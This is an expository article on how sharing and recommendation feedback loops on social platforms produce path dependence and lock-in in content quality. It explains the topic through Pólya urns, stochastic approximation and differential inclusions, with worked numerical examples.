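# Feedback loops between sharing and recommendation, and their long-run effect on content quality

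## What is the loop between sharing and recommending, and what is lock-in?

Social media platforms choose the items in each user's feed based largely on what earlier users did. When someone shares or upvotes an item, the platform records it, and the record affects what later users see and share. Economists, probabilists and computer scientists study this loop because small differences near the start can grow into large and lasting ones. For example, *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2026) models a platform that carries true and false news. In the model, the same rules and starting mix of stories can lead, by chance, to a platform where about 59% of stories are true or to one where about 17% are.

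### One turn of the loop

In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, a platform shows a user one story at random, and the user decides whether to share it. Each share adds a fixed number of copies of the story to the platform, called the reach (ρ). Every period also adds one new true story and a fixed number of new false ones, whatever the user does. In their example, the reach is 40 and five new false stories arrive per period. If the platform starts with 100 stories, half of them true, sharing a true story raises the proportion of true stories from 50% to 62% (91 of 146), while sharing a false one lowers it to 35% (51 of 146). The next user draws from the changed pool. On a platform with 100,000 stories, the same decision would move the proportion by only about 0.02 percentage points, so early events, when the pool is small, matter most.

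Users in this model want to share true stories, and they stop sharing altogether once true stories become rare enough. The platform then fills only with new material, which has one true story for every five false ones, hence the 17%. If true stories stay common, users keep sharing and screen out enough false stories to hold the proportion of true stories near 59%.

Sharing can also work through popularity counts. *Learning from Viral Content* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) models a platform where every story starts with a popularity score of 1 and gains a point each time somebody shares it. For each place in the next feed, the platform picks a story in proportion to its score with probability λ, the virality weight, and otherwise picks one uniformly at random. The user shares some of these stories and posts one new story, which changes the scores again. At λ = 1, a story with twice the score is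 twice as likely to appear, while at λ = 0 past shares don't affect the feed, so there is no loop. Dasaratha and He quote a 2009 post on Reddit's company blog about the same process in comment rankings, where early upvotes moved a comment to the top and more people then read it and voted on it.

Commercial recommenders add a prediction step. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a statistical model learns from logs of past behaviour how likely each user is to click, like, watch or buy each item, and the platform shows the items with the highest predictions. The user's reactions then become new training data. Creators also watch the results and move towards formats and topics that the platform promotes. All these versions involve reinforcement, meaning that an item or behaviour that has succeeded becomes more likely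 to be shown or repeated.

### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of reinforcement is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random and put it back along with another of the same colour. A draw represents an item appearing in a feed and being shared, and the added ball represents the extra exposure the item gains.

After three draws, the four possible numbers of reds are equally likely. The chance of drawing red three times is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders with two reds also have a chance of 1/12 each, so the chance of exactly two reds is 1/4. By symmetry, the chances of one red and of no reds are also 1/4. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) gives the general calculation. After n draws, any particular order with r reds has probability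 r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(r!(n − r)!) such orders, so the probability of r reds is the product, 1/(n + 1), for every possible r.

As the urn fills, each new ball changes the red share less, and the share settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a run is as likely to settle between 90% and 100% red as between 45% and 55%. The final share varies much less if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 instead of 0.29.

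Mailler describes a second way to produce exactly the same sequences of colours, which is to pick a number between 0 and 1 at random and then flip a coin with that probability of red at every step. As a result, someone studying a real platform cannot tell from a single run whether red did well because of early luck or because it had a fixed advantage from the start. Telling these apart takes several runs from the same starting point. The Music Lab experiment did this by running parallel copies of one music site.

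Most models of platforms use a generalized Pólya urn, a random process that adds balls of several colours each period with probabilities that depend on the current mix. The mix can have just one possible limit, or a few. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) discusses an urn that Bernard Friedman introduced in 1949. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. The red share always approaches one half in the long run, despite the strong reinforcement. When the urn is 90% red, for example, the expected share of red among the new balls is 89.92%. This slight pull towards the middle disappears only when the share is one half.

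The urn has two possible limits if we instead draw three balls, putting each one back, and add a ball of the majority colour. At 60% red the next addition is red with probability 64.8%, and at 40% red with probability 35.2%, so whichever colour leads tends to extend its lead. Pemantle shows that this urn ends up all red or all blue, never at an even split. The news models have less extreme limits because new stories of both kinds keep arriving, so neither kind can take over completely.

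### Three outcomes that look alike

A platform that is full of poor content and shows no sign of improving could be in any of three situations, and the remedy depends on which one.

The platform may have only one long-run state, a bad one. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, if the inflow of false stories is high enough, then on every run users stop sharing and the proportion of true stories goes to the same low value. Restarting such a platform would lead to the same result, so improving it would require changing its rules or inputs.

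Alternatively, a platform may have several possible long-run states, and early chance events determine which one it reaches, even with the same rules and starting point. This is called path dependence. Lock-in occurs when the platform converges to one of those states and ordinary random events no longer move it to another. A large enough shock still might, and Danenberg and Fudenberg point out that a sudden influx of false stories is more likely to change the result while the platform is small.

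The platform may also be in a long bad spell that will eventually end. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) stresses the ergodic theorem, which applies to a process that has finitely many states, follows fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route. Such a process has a unique long-run distribution, so history eventually stops mattering, though this can take a long time. Suppose a platform has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of switching between a good and a bad state. Over the long run it spends half its time in each, but an observer who arrives during a bad spell and watches for a year has a 69% chance of seeing no change. The theorem does not apply to the urns because they grow forever and so keep reaching new states. A platform that built its feeds from only the latest thousand stories would not be growing in this sense, and its apparent lock-in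 could be temporary.

Page also distinguishes history's effect on what happens next from its effect on the long-run outcome, which people often confuse. In his Balancing Process, each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, so every draw changes the odds of the next one, but the urn always ends up evenly split. Reinforcement doesn't guarantee more than one possible long-run outcome either. Page constructs an urn in which drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but brown comes to dominate on every run because its reinforcement is much stronger. He would not even call the basic Pólya urn path-dependent, since only the number of past reds and blues matters there, not their order. Most of the platform literature uses the term more loosely, as does the definition above.

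In real cases, a platform's rules rarely stay fixed. Danenberg and Fudenberg mention two Reddit communities about COVID-19 that began with similar users and content. Reddit made one the official community, with stricter moderation. The official community attracted science enthusiasts, while the other became a hub for conspiracy theories. The episode fits the idea that early events have lasting effects, but the stricter moderation could explain much of the difference by itself.

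### Where the ideas came from

According to Mailler, Andrey Markov studied the basic urn in 1906. George Pólya later used it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. Pemantle notes that researchers in many fields then rediscovered the urn's random limit under other names, and that it was mainly economists who called it "lock-in".

In economics the idea grew out of increasing returns, where a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody has a preference about which side of the road to use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. His formal model has two technologies and two kinds of adopter, each with a natural favourite. In a version from Puffert's *Path Dependence*, each adopter gets a payoff of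 10 from the favourite and 8 from the rival, plus 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of the chosen technology. When one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who naturally favour the other do better by joining the majority, so the lead can only grow. This lock-in is stronger than the urn's, because the minority choice disappears, whereas the urn settles because each event counts for less and less. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, brought the two traditions together by analysing urns whose probabilities are non-linear functions of the current mix, and in which early fluctuations select among several possible outcomes.

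Economists have argued for decades about whether lock-in produces bad results. Arthur held that it could. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people who can foresee a better outcome often find ways to coordinate on it, and that a supplier with the better product can win early adopters by pricing below cost. They also disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. According to Puffert, they showed that the dramatic claims for the rival Dvorak layout rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%.

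Their objection seems weaker for ordinary users of a feed, who individually gain almost nothing from improving what strangers will see later. It is stronger for the platform's owner, who can see the whole system and change the rules. The keyboard dispute also shows why research on feeds needs separate evidence that a system is locked in and that it is locked in to something bad.

The third source is the theory of social learning. In the herding models published in 1992 by Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, people copy those who went before them, and a few mistaken early choices can mislead everyone who follows. Dasaratha and He add a feed to this kind of model. Their users see other people's stories, not just their choices, but the feed selects which stories they see. New private information also keeps affecting what people share, but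 the platform can still settle on the wrong answer.

### What counts as quality

Researchers need a measure of content quality to call an outcome bad, and they use at least four. Danenberg and Fudenberg use the share of stories on the platform that are true. Dasaratha and He use what they call viral accuracy, which is the share of all popularity points that belong to correct stories. Models of markets for songs or videos often use an item's appeal, meaning how much people would like it if they knew nothing about its popularity. Models of creators tend to use the effort that goes into making an item.

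These measures can differ widely for the same platform. Suppose a platform has two true stories with one popularity point each, and two false stories with one and five points. Half the stories are true, but viral accuracy is only 25%. This kind of gap can last indefinitely in Dasaratha and He's model. Most stories that users post are true, so most stories on the platform are too, but most of what appears in feeds can still be false. The gap is smaller in Danenberg and Fudenberg's model because every share adds copies that count as stories, so their measure already reflects popularity.

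Engagement, which covers views, likes, re-shares and purchases, should not count as a measure of quality. De Pasquale and colleagues write that most recommenders optimise mainly for engagement, so it is the signal that drives the loop. But engagement depends partly on exposure, because nobody can like an item the platform never showed them, and items at the top of a list get more attention whatever their merits. If popularity counted as quality, the most popular items would be the best by definition, and we could not ask whether the loop had promoted the wrong ones.

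Engagement still carries some information about quality. Danenberg and Fudenberg cite experiments by Chen, Pennycook and Rand in which perceived accuracy influenced sharing more than any other factor. But perceived accuracy can differ from actual accuracy, and how well engagement tracks quality depends on the model. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's worst outcome, users stop sharing, so a platform watching its share counts would notice the problem. In Dasaratha and He's model, every user with a feed shares the same number of stories whether the feed is mostly right or mostly wrong, so the platform couldn't tell the difference from share counts.

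## How can a random platform be reduced to an equation?

The mix of stories on a platform depends on thousands of chance events, but in many models the share of good content can settle at only a few values, which researchers can find by solving one equation. Stochastic approximation, the method they use, separates each period's change in the share into an average part, called the drift, and a random part with a mean of zero. If the platform keeps growing, the effect of the random part eventually becomes negligible.

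### The change in one period

Suppose a platform has N stories and a share y of them are good. During the next period b stories arrive, and a share a of these are good. The platform then has yN + ab good stories out of N + b, so the change is:

new share − old share = b/(N + b) × (a − y)

The share of good stories moves from y towards a, covering a fraction b/(N + b) of the distance. If two good stories arrive on a platform with 998 stories, half of them good, the share moves 2/1,000 of the way from 50% to 100%, a rise of 0.1 percentage points.

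The arriving share a is random, but its average depends only on the current mix. The drift, g(y), is that average minus y. The rest is noise, which has a mean of zero whatever happened earlier. This gives the standard form:

new share = old share + step size × (drift + noise + error)

If the platform never deletes anything and b stories arrive every period, it has about bn stories after n periods, so the step size is about 1/n.

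The error term covers small departures from this ideal and must vanish as the platform grows. One departure is the initial stock of stories, which makes the step slightly smaller than 1/n. Another is that the number of arrivals can depend on chance. In the example from Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, 46 stories arrive if the user shares and only six if not, so the step's size depends on its direction. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) studies urns in which the number of balls added depends on the colour drawn. The drift must then weight each outcome by the number of balls it adds. The remaining bias in each step is at most a constant divided by the square of the number of balls, which is too small to affect the limit.

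Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced this form in 1951. As Renlund explains, they wanted to find the input that makes a system produce a chosen output on average, when every measurement of the output is noisy. Someone might want the oven setting that gives 200 degrees but have an unreliable thermometer. The procedure is to try a setting, measure the temperature, and adjust the setting in proportion to the shortfall. The nth adjustment is scaled by 1/n, so later measurement errors have less effect. Robbins and Monro had to choose shrinking steps, but on a platform that keeps all its stories, the steps shrink automatically because each new story is a smaller share of the total.

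### Why the path follows the drift

The basic convergence theorem requires that the step sizes add up to infinity, their squares add up to a finite number, the noise is bounded, and the drift is a continuous function of the share. Steps of 1/n meet the first two conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

Without the first condition, the share could stop changing before it reached a steady state. For example, if each step were half the size of the previous one, all the later steps together would only equal the first, which might not be enough to get there.

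The second condition limits the noise. The variance of each random push is proportional to the square of the step, and the variances add up because the pushes are uncorrelated. The total variance of all future noise is therefore finite, and it falls towards zero as the platform grows. If two independently chosen stories arrive each period, the future noise on a platform with N stories has a total standard deviation of at most about 1/(2√N). This limit is 5 percentage points at 100 stories, 0.5 at 10,000 and 0.05 at a million.

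Pemantle gives a short proof that the share must then approach a steady state. Take a range of shares, say from 55% to 65%, where the drift is always above some positive amount. On every run, after some time, the noise can no longer push the share down by more than, say, one percentage point. If the share is in this range after that time, the upward drift keeps adding up without limit, so the share must leave through the top. It can't fall back through the range, because only noise could carry it down and too little noise remains. The same argument rules out every other range where the drift is clearly positive or negative, so the share can only settle at a steady state.

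Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved a result of this kind for an urn that adds one ball at a time. The chance that the new ball is red can be any given function f of the current red share y, so the drift is f(y) − y. Pólya's urn is the special case where f(y) = y. Its drift is zero everywhere, so every share is a steady state and the noise alone determines the limit. The share still settles because the total noise is finite.

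The share also has a closer link to the differential equation dy/dt = g(y), where t is the sum of the step sizes so far, not the number of periods. With steps of about 1/n, t grows like the logarithm of the platform's size, so one unit of t passes each time the platform becomes about 2.7 times as large. If the drift also has a bounded slope, the share's path stays close to a solution over any fixed length of t, and gets closer the later we start watching. Danenberg and Fudenberg need an extension of this result because their users stop sharing abruptly at a threshold, which makes the drift jump there.

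### An example with two possible outcomes

Suppose each period adds one fresh story and one copy of an existing story. The fresh story is good with probability 1/2. The copy is good with probability y³/(y³ + (1 − y)³), so the feed strongly favours whichever kind is already more common. Quality here means the share of stories on the platform that are good, with copies included. The expected share of good stories among the two arrivals is the average of the two probabilities, so the drift is:

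g(y) = ½ × (½ + y³/(y³ + (1 − y)³)) − y

| Share of good stories now | Chance that the copy is good | Expected good share of arrivals | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 25.8% | +0.058 |
| 27.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 0 |
| 40% | 22.9% | 36.4% | −0.036 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 77.1% | 63.6% | +0.036 |
| 72.4% | 94.7% | 72.4% | 0 |
| 80% | 98.5% | 74.2% | −0.058 |

To find the steady states exactly, let u be the number of good stories per bad story, so that y = u/(1 + u). The copy is then good with probability u³/(1 + u³). Setting the drift to zero gives u³/(1 + u³) = (3u − 1)/(2(1 + u)), which simplifies to u³ − 4u² + 4u − 1 = 0, or (u − 1)(u² − 3u + 1) = 0. The solutions are u = 1, u ≈ 2.618 and u ≈ 0.382, which correspond to y = 0.5, y ≈ 0.724 and y ≈ 0.276.

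The slope of the drift determines which of these steady states are stable. At 0.5 the slope is +0.5, so a share slightly above 0.5 tends to rise and a share slightly below tends to fall, which makes this steady state unstable. At the other two the slope is −0.625, so nearby shares tend to move back towards them and both are stable. According to the differential equation, a small gap from 0.5 doubles each time the platform quadruples in size, while a small gap from 0.724 halves each time the platform roughly triples.

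As in the news models, the fresh stories keep the limits away from 0 and 1. They can also remove the path dependence. If they make up a fraction c of arrivals and the copying rule uses a power r instead of 3, the slope at 0.5 is (1 − c)r − 1, and there are two stable states only if this is positive. When half the arrivals are fresh, r must be above 2 for there to be two stable states. If r is 3 and there are two fresh stories for every copy, the slope at 0.5 is zero, and an even split is the only possible limit.

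### Which steady states can be limits

The share converges to a stable steady state with positive probability as long as the process can get near it. In the example, any finite sequence of good and bad arrivals can occur, so some runs get close to 0.724 when the platform is already large. Little noise remains by then, so the drift will probably keep the share near 0.724. Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved the general convergence result for their urn, and Renlund extended it to a broader class of processes.

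The condition about getting near the state matters. Renlund describes an urn that never adds a white ball while white balls make up half the urn or less. If the urn starts in that range, it can never reach a stable state where the white share is above one half.

The share has no chance of converging to a repelling state if there is always enough noise nearby. Pemantle proved this in two steps. First, suppose the share is very close to a repelling state at 0.5 when the platform has N stories. The noise still to come is of the order of 1/√N, so there is a reasonable chance that it will carry the share about that far from 0.5. Second, the drift then pushes the share further out, and the remaining noise is not large enough to guarantee its return. The chance of permanent escape therefore stays above some fixed positive number, however large the platform is, so the share eventually escapes on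 every run. Without noise, a platform that started at exactly 0.5 would stay there.

This proof doesn't work for shares of 0 and 1, because the noise disappears there. A platform with almost no good stories almost never draws one. Renlund deals with this case separately. Suppose drawing a white ball adds three white balls and drawing a black one adds two black balls. The drift is towards white at every mix, so the all-black state is repelling. Renlund shows that the urn cannot converge to that state, because white draws keep occurring and the number of white balls grows without limit.

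A steady state can also be a touchpoint, which is stable from one side only. One appears in the example if we lower p, the probability that a fresh story is good, from 1/2 to about 0.427. As p falls, the upper stable state and the repelling state move towards each other until they merge at a share of about 0.615. The drift is then negative on both sides of 0.615, so a share slightly above it falls towards it and a share slightly below it falls away.

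In 1991, Pemantle found when an urn can converge to a touchpoint. With steps of 1/n, this depends on whether s, the absolute value of the drift's slope on the stable side, is greater than 1/2. The gap between the share and the touchpoint shrinks roughly like 1/nˢ, while the remaining noise shrinks like 1/√n. When s is below 1/2, the gap shrinks more slowly than the noise, so the share can stay on the stable side forever. When s is above 1/2, the noise eventually carries the share across the touchpoint, and the drift then moves it away. A smooth drift curve has zero slope at a touchpoint, so convergence is possible in the example.

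Some models have more than two possible limits. *Coexistence in preferential attachment networks* (Antunović, Mossel and Rácz, 2013) studies a growing network whose members each hold one of two views. In one version, each newcomer makes nine connections, more often to members who already have many. If at least seven of the nine lead to people with the same view, the newcomer adopts that view with probability 95%. If neither view reaches seven, the newcomer picks one by flipping a fair coin. The drift is zero at five points, but two of them are repelling, so only the other three can be limits. At these, about 5.5%, 50% or 94.5% of members hold the first view.

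With three or more kinds of content, the equation describes several shares at once, and the slope no longer determines stability by itself. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) treats a market with many products as a Robbins–Monro process and tests stability using the eigenvalues of the matrix of the drift's derivatives. A steady state is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and unstable if any has a positive real part. With several shares, the process may also never settle, and Pemantle notes that some processes of this kind follow cycles.

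### Feeds that discount old engagement

All the results above assume that steps shrink, which happens when every past event counts equally. A feed might instead give recent engagement more weight. Suppose the platform reduces the weight of all older engagement by a fraction x each period. Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, point out that after n periods the newest period's share of the total weight is roughly the larger of 1/n and x. If x is 1%, the steps shrink for about the first 100 periods and then stay at about 1%.

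Constant steps add up to infinity, but so do their squares, so the noise never dies out. A process with small constant steps still follows the differential equation for a while. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) bounds the chance that the process strays from the equation's solution by more than a given distance over a fixed time, and this chance falls exponentially as the steps get smaller. *Constant Step Stochastic Approximations Involving Differential Inclusions* (2016) extends the small-step approach to drifts that jump.

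Over a longer time, a process with constant steps need not lock in. Suppose the platform in the example weights stories in this way, and y is now the good share of the total weight. If x is 1%, y fluctuates around 0.724 with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. Eventually an unusual run of bad arrivals will take y below 0.5, and the drift will then pull it towards 0.276, until it later switches back. The average wait for a switch rises very quickly as x falls. By a rough calculation, it is a few thousand periods when x is 5% and tens of millions when x is 1%, which is long enough that a platform could look locked in for its entire existence.

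Discounting the past can also create lock-in. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* cites Herman Rubin's result that a Pólya urn with discounting eventually produces only one colour, whereas an ordinary urn keeps producing both. The platform in the example avoids this lock-in because new stories of both kinds keep arriving.

Pemantle and Skyrms studied how long this kind of trap takes to appear. In their model, each person in a group invites two others to join an activity each period, and people who have spent more time together are more likely to meet again. With any discounting, the group always eventually splits into separate cliques of three to five people. In simulations with six people, two cliques of three formed when the discount rate x was 40%, but all six people were still well connected after several thousand periods when x was 20%. They proved that for groups of six or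 more, the time before the group splits can grow exponentially with 1/x, which explains why the group had not yet split in the runs at 20%.

### Probabilities and waiting times

The convergence theorems show which limits are possible but not how likely each one is. In the example, the two limits are equally likely by symmetry if the platform starts with equal numbers of good and bad stories. Other starting points require simulation or approximation. If we treat the drift near 0.5 as linear and the noise as normally distributed, a platform that starts with 52 good stories out of 100 has roughly a 70% chance of ending at 0.724. With 5,200 good stories out of 10,000, the same approximation gives a probability of almost 100%.

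Dasaratha and He's model of viral news has no closed-form expression for the probability of reaching each steady state, even if users follow a fixed sharing rule. This matters more than in most models because users don't know which steady state the platform is near and use these probabilities to judge how much to trust what they see.

The theorems don't give waiting times either. The differential equation is a rough guide once the noise is small, but we can't use it to predict how long a particular run will stay near a repelling state. Pemantle wrote in 2007 that nobody had worked out how quickly the probability of being far from a stable state declines, even when there is only one stable state.

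Where the equation does give an estimate, the wait can be extremely long, because t grows only with the logarithm of the platform's size. If fresh stories in the example are good with probability 0.4, the only steady state is at about 21% good. But a platform that starts with 1,000 stories, 70% of them good, would typically need to grow to about 14 million stories before the good share fell to 50%. Someone watching it would probably think it had settled at a high level of quality.

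Friedman's urn is a more extreme case, because it adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour for every one of the other. Its share drifts towards one half at a rate of only (1 − 2y)/1,001, so the urn must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ to halve the gap. On any realistic timescale, early luck determines the share, as in Pólya's urn.

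## What if users change behaviour abruptly at a threshold?

The convergence theorem in the previous section requires the drift to change gradually as the mix of content changes. Users who always pick their best option can break this condition, because a tiny change in the mix can switch them from one action to another. Mathematicians handle these abrupt switches by replacing the differential equation with a differential inclusion, which allows a range of rates of change at the threshold. With two kinds of content, the share of good content normally still settles at a steady state, which can now be the threshold itself, but with three or more kinds the shares may never settle.

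### Why the drift jumps

Suppose a user gains 1 from sharing a true story and loses 1 from sharing a false one, but cannot tell them apart. If a fraction y of the stories are true, the expected payoff from sharing is y − (1 − y), or 2y − 1. This payoff rises smoothly, from −0.002 when 49.9% of stories are true to +0.002 when 50.1% are. But a user who always picks the better option never shares in the first case and always shares in the second, so the expected mix of new stories jumps when y crosses 50%.

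Jumps like this are common in game theory. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) discusses fictitious play, in which each player picks the best reply to the average of the opponents' past actions. The best reply can switch suddenly as the average changes. If players instead make small random errors, with probabilities that vary smoothly, the drift is continuous and an ordinary differential equation is enough.

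Suppose one story arrives each period, and let quality, y, be the share of stories on the platform that are good. When y is below 0.5, users are wary and the next story is good with probability 0.7. When y is above 0.5, users become careless and the probability falls to 0.3. The drift of y is therefore 0.7 − y below the threshold and 0.3 − y above it.

If the platform starts with 1,000 stories, 20% of them good, it will have about 2,500 stories when the share of good stories reaches 50%. The drift is then +0.2 just below the threshold and −0.2 just above it, so the share stays close to 50%. The ordinary theorem would have the share converge to a point where the drift is zero, but no such point exists, whichever rule users follow at exactly 50%. The differential equation also has no solution once the share reaches 50%. If users are careless at exactly 50%, for example, the share has to fall,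 but as soon as it drops below 50% it has to rise.

### Differential inclusions

A differential inclusion has the form dy/dt ∈ F(y), where F(y) is the set of allowed rates of change when the share is y. F(y) contains only the drift, except at a threshold, where it contains the drifts on either side and every value between them. In the example, F(0.5) = [−0.2, 0.2].

A solution is a continuous path whose slope belongs to F(y) at almost every moment, and whose total change equals the integral of its slope. The path can have kinks. In the example, it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then stays there, because zero is one of the allowed rates at 0.5, so 0.5 is a steady state. It is stable because the drift on both sides points towards it.

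The values between the two drifts are included because a share that keeps crossing the threshold moves, on average, at a mixture of the two speeds. To stay at 0.5, users must be wary half the time and careless half the time. If the threshold were 0.6, they would have to be wary three-quarters of the time, since ¾ × 0.7 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.6. These fractions could also be probabilities, if users are indifferent at the threshold and choose at random.

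Swapping the two drifts makes the next story good with probability 0.3 when fewer than half the stories are good and 0.7 when more than half are. F(0.5) is still [−0.2, 0.2], so 0.5 is still a steady state, but it is now repelling because the drift on both sides points away from it. There are stable steady states at 0.3 and 0.7. A solution that starts at 0.5 can stay there forever or leave at any time in either direction, so an inclusion can have many solutions from the same starting point, whereas an ordinary differential equation with a smooth drift has only one.

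Abrupt behaviour also changes how strongly the platform is held at a steady state or pushed away from one. In the original example, once the share has reached 50%, the numbers of good and bad stories differ by only about 1.25 on average, however large the platform is. If every new story were good with probability 1/2, the typical difference at 10,000 stories would be about 100. In the swapped example, a small lead almost decides the outcome. If the platform has 503 good stories and 498 bad ones, the chance that the bad ones ever catch up is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%. Even then the platform could still end at 0.7, so its overall chance of ending there is about 99.3%. In the previous section's smooth example, the same lead would give the better outcome a probability of only about 59%.

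Real users probably don't all switch at the same point. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 45% and 55%, the drift in both examples would be steep but continuous, and the steady states would not change. The inclusion is therefore exact when users' thresholds are identical and a reasonable approximation when they are close together.

### From a random path to its limit

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin extended stochastic approximation to differential inclusions. Their argument has four steps.

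We first turn the sequence of shares into a continuous path. We plot the share after each period against time, with the time between points equal to the step size, and join the points with straight lines. The step sizes must shrink to zero and add up to infinity, as 1/n does.

The second step shows that this path is a perturbed solution of the inclusion. This means that, once we subtract the noise, the path's slope is close to a rate of change allowed at some nearby share, and the gaps in both slope and share shrink to zero over time. The cumulative effect of the noise over any fixed length of time must also shrink to zero, and steps of 1/n and noise with mean zero and bounded variance are enough to ensure this. The jump in the drift does not affect the noise condition, which does not involve F.

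Third, Benaïm and colleagues show that over any fixed length of time, the path eventually stays as close as we like to some solution of the inclusion. With a smooth drift, the usual proof limits how fast two nearby solutions can separate. Roth and Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Approximations with Constant Step Size and Differential Inclusions*, explain that this doesn't work for inclusions because two solutions can start at the same point and move apart. Benaïm and colleagues instead take later and later stretches of the path and prove that any limit of these stretches must be a solution. This step requires F(y) to have no gaps at a threshold, because the limit can average slopes from both sides and F(y) must include those averages.

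The last step concerns the limit set, which consists of the values that the path keeps approaching, however late we look. Benaïm and colleagues prove that this set is internally chain transitive, which means we can get from any point in the set to any other by following solutions that stay inside the set, with a finite number of small jumps between them. This must be possible however small we require the jumps to be and however long we must follow each solution before jumping.

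With a single share, this condition means that the share must settle at a steady state if the steady states are isolated, meaning that each has some space around it containing no others. In the swapped example, suppose the share kept moving between 55% and 65% forever. The drift is positive throughout this range, so every solution moves up. Only tiny jumps can bring the share down, and after each one we must follow a solution long enough for its rise to more than cancel the jump. We can't get from 65% to 55%, so the range is not internally chain transitive. Because the steady states are isolated, every range of shares includes a stretch where this argument applies, so the limit set must be a single point. A solution must be able to stay there, so the point is a steady state.

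Without isolated steady states, the theorem may not be enough to show that the share converges. In Pólya's urn, for example, the drift is zero everywhere, so small jumps can move the share in either direction and every range of shares is internally chain transitive. The theorem alone would therefore allow the share to wander forever, and we can rule this out only because the total noise is finite.

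*Stochastic Approximation with Discontinuous Dynamics, Differential Inclusions, and Applications* (Nguyen and Yin, 2021) extends the method to study how fast such processes converge. It shows that, under extra regularity conditions, the suitably magnified error follows a stochastic differential inclusion, a differential inclusion with random noise added.

### Urns that change their rules

To apply this theory to a platform, Danenberg and Fudenberg define a piecewise generalized Pólya urn. They start with an ordinary generalized urn containing balls of two colours. It never loses balls, and each period it gains at least one and at most some fixed number. The probability of each possible addition depends only on the current share of one colour, and changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in that share. A piecewise urn divides the possible shares, from 0 to 1, into a finite number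 of intervals and follows the rule of a different urn of this kind in each. At a boundary, it picks one of the two neighbouring rules at random, with fixed positive probabilities.

They considered extending Hill, Lane and Sudderth's results instead, but those results are for urns that add one ball at a time, and it isn't obvious how to adapt the proofs when more than two changes are possible in a period. The earlier result about reaching each stable state also requires continuous probabilities.

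The number of new stories can also jump at a threshold. Danenberg and Fudenberg therefore measure the drift as the expected number of new true stories minus y times the expected number of all new stories. Suppose wary users add two stories per period, 70% of them true, and careless users add ten, 30% of them true. At a threshold of 0.5, the drift is 1.4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4 when users are wary and 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 when they are careless, so F(0.5) = [−2, 0.4]. The threshold is still stable, but users must now be wary in five-sixths of the periods to keep the share there, and half of the new stories then come from wary periods and half from careless ones.

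Danenberg and Fudenberg prove two general theorems. The first is that if the steady states are isolated, the share converges to one of them with probability 1. To prove this, they apply Benaïm and colleagues' four-step method, using one over the number of balls as the step size. The step size is random because the number of balls is, but it always shrinks at the required rate.

Their second theorem rules out convergence to a repelling steady state if there is enough noise nearby. The average size of the upward random pushes, rescaled for the size of the urn, must stay above some fixed positive number. The downward pushes then have the same average size, because the noise has a mean of zero. The proof uses a result of Pemantle's that doesn't need a continuous drift.

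The noise condition can fail when users change behaviour abruptly at a threshold. If they stop sharing on one side of it, and the platform adds the same new stories every period, nothing on that side is random. Danenberg and Fudenberg need a separate argument for this case in their model of false news. If the share keeps entering the region without noise, the drift there keeps carrying it away from the threshold, so the share can't converge to the threshold. If the share eventually stops entering that region, only the noisy side matters and the second theorem applies.

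Neither theorem shows whether the share can converge to a threshold that is stable from one side only, like the touchpoints in the previous section. Such a threshold requires one of the two drifts to be exactly zero there, which would be a coincidence. Danenberg and Fudenberg exclude this case by assumption.

### Reaching a stable state

The two theorems exclude some limits but do not show that the share can reach each of the others. *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems* (Faure and Roth, 2010) gives a general condition for reaching a limit. The condition concerns attractors. An attractor is a set that all nearby solutions approach and no solution leaves, such as a stable steady state. Its basin is the set of points from which every solution ends up at the attractor.

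Faure and Roth call a point attainable if, after any given time, the process still has a positive probability of coming as close to it as we like. If an attainable point lies in an attractor's basin, the process converges to that attractor with positive probability. As in the smooth case, little noise remains if the process enters the basin late enough. The process may follow different solutions over different stretches of time, but every solution that starts in the basin leads to the attractor.

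In the swapped example, the basin of 0.3 contains every share below 0.5, and the basin of 0.7 contains every share above 0.5. The threshold itself is in neither basin, because solutions that start there can go either way. Any finite sequence of good and bad stories can occur, so the share can enter either basin at any time, and both 0.3 and 0.7 are possible limits from any starting mix. The condition would fail on a platform where users had stopped sharing and new stories could never bring them back.

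Danenberg and Fudenberg prove their own version for piecewise urns. If the share is near a stable state and the urn is large enough, the share has at least a 50% chance of staying within a given range around that state forever.

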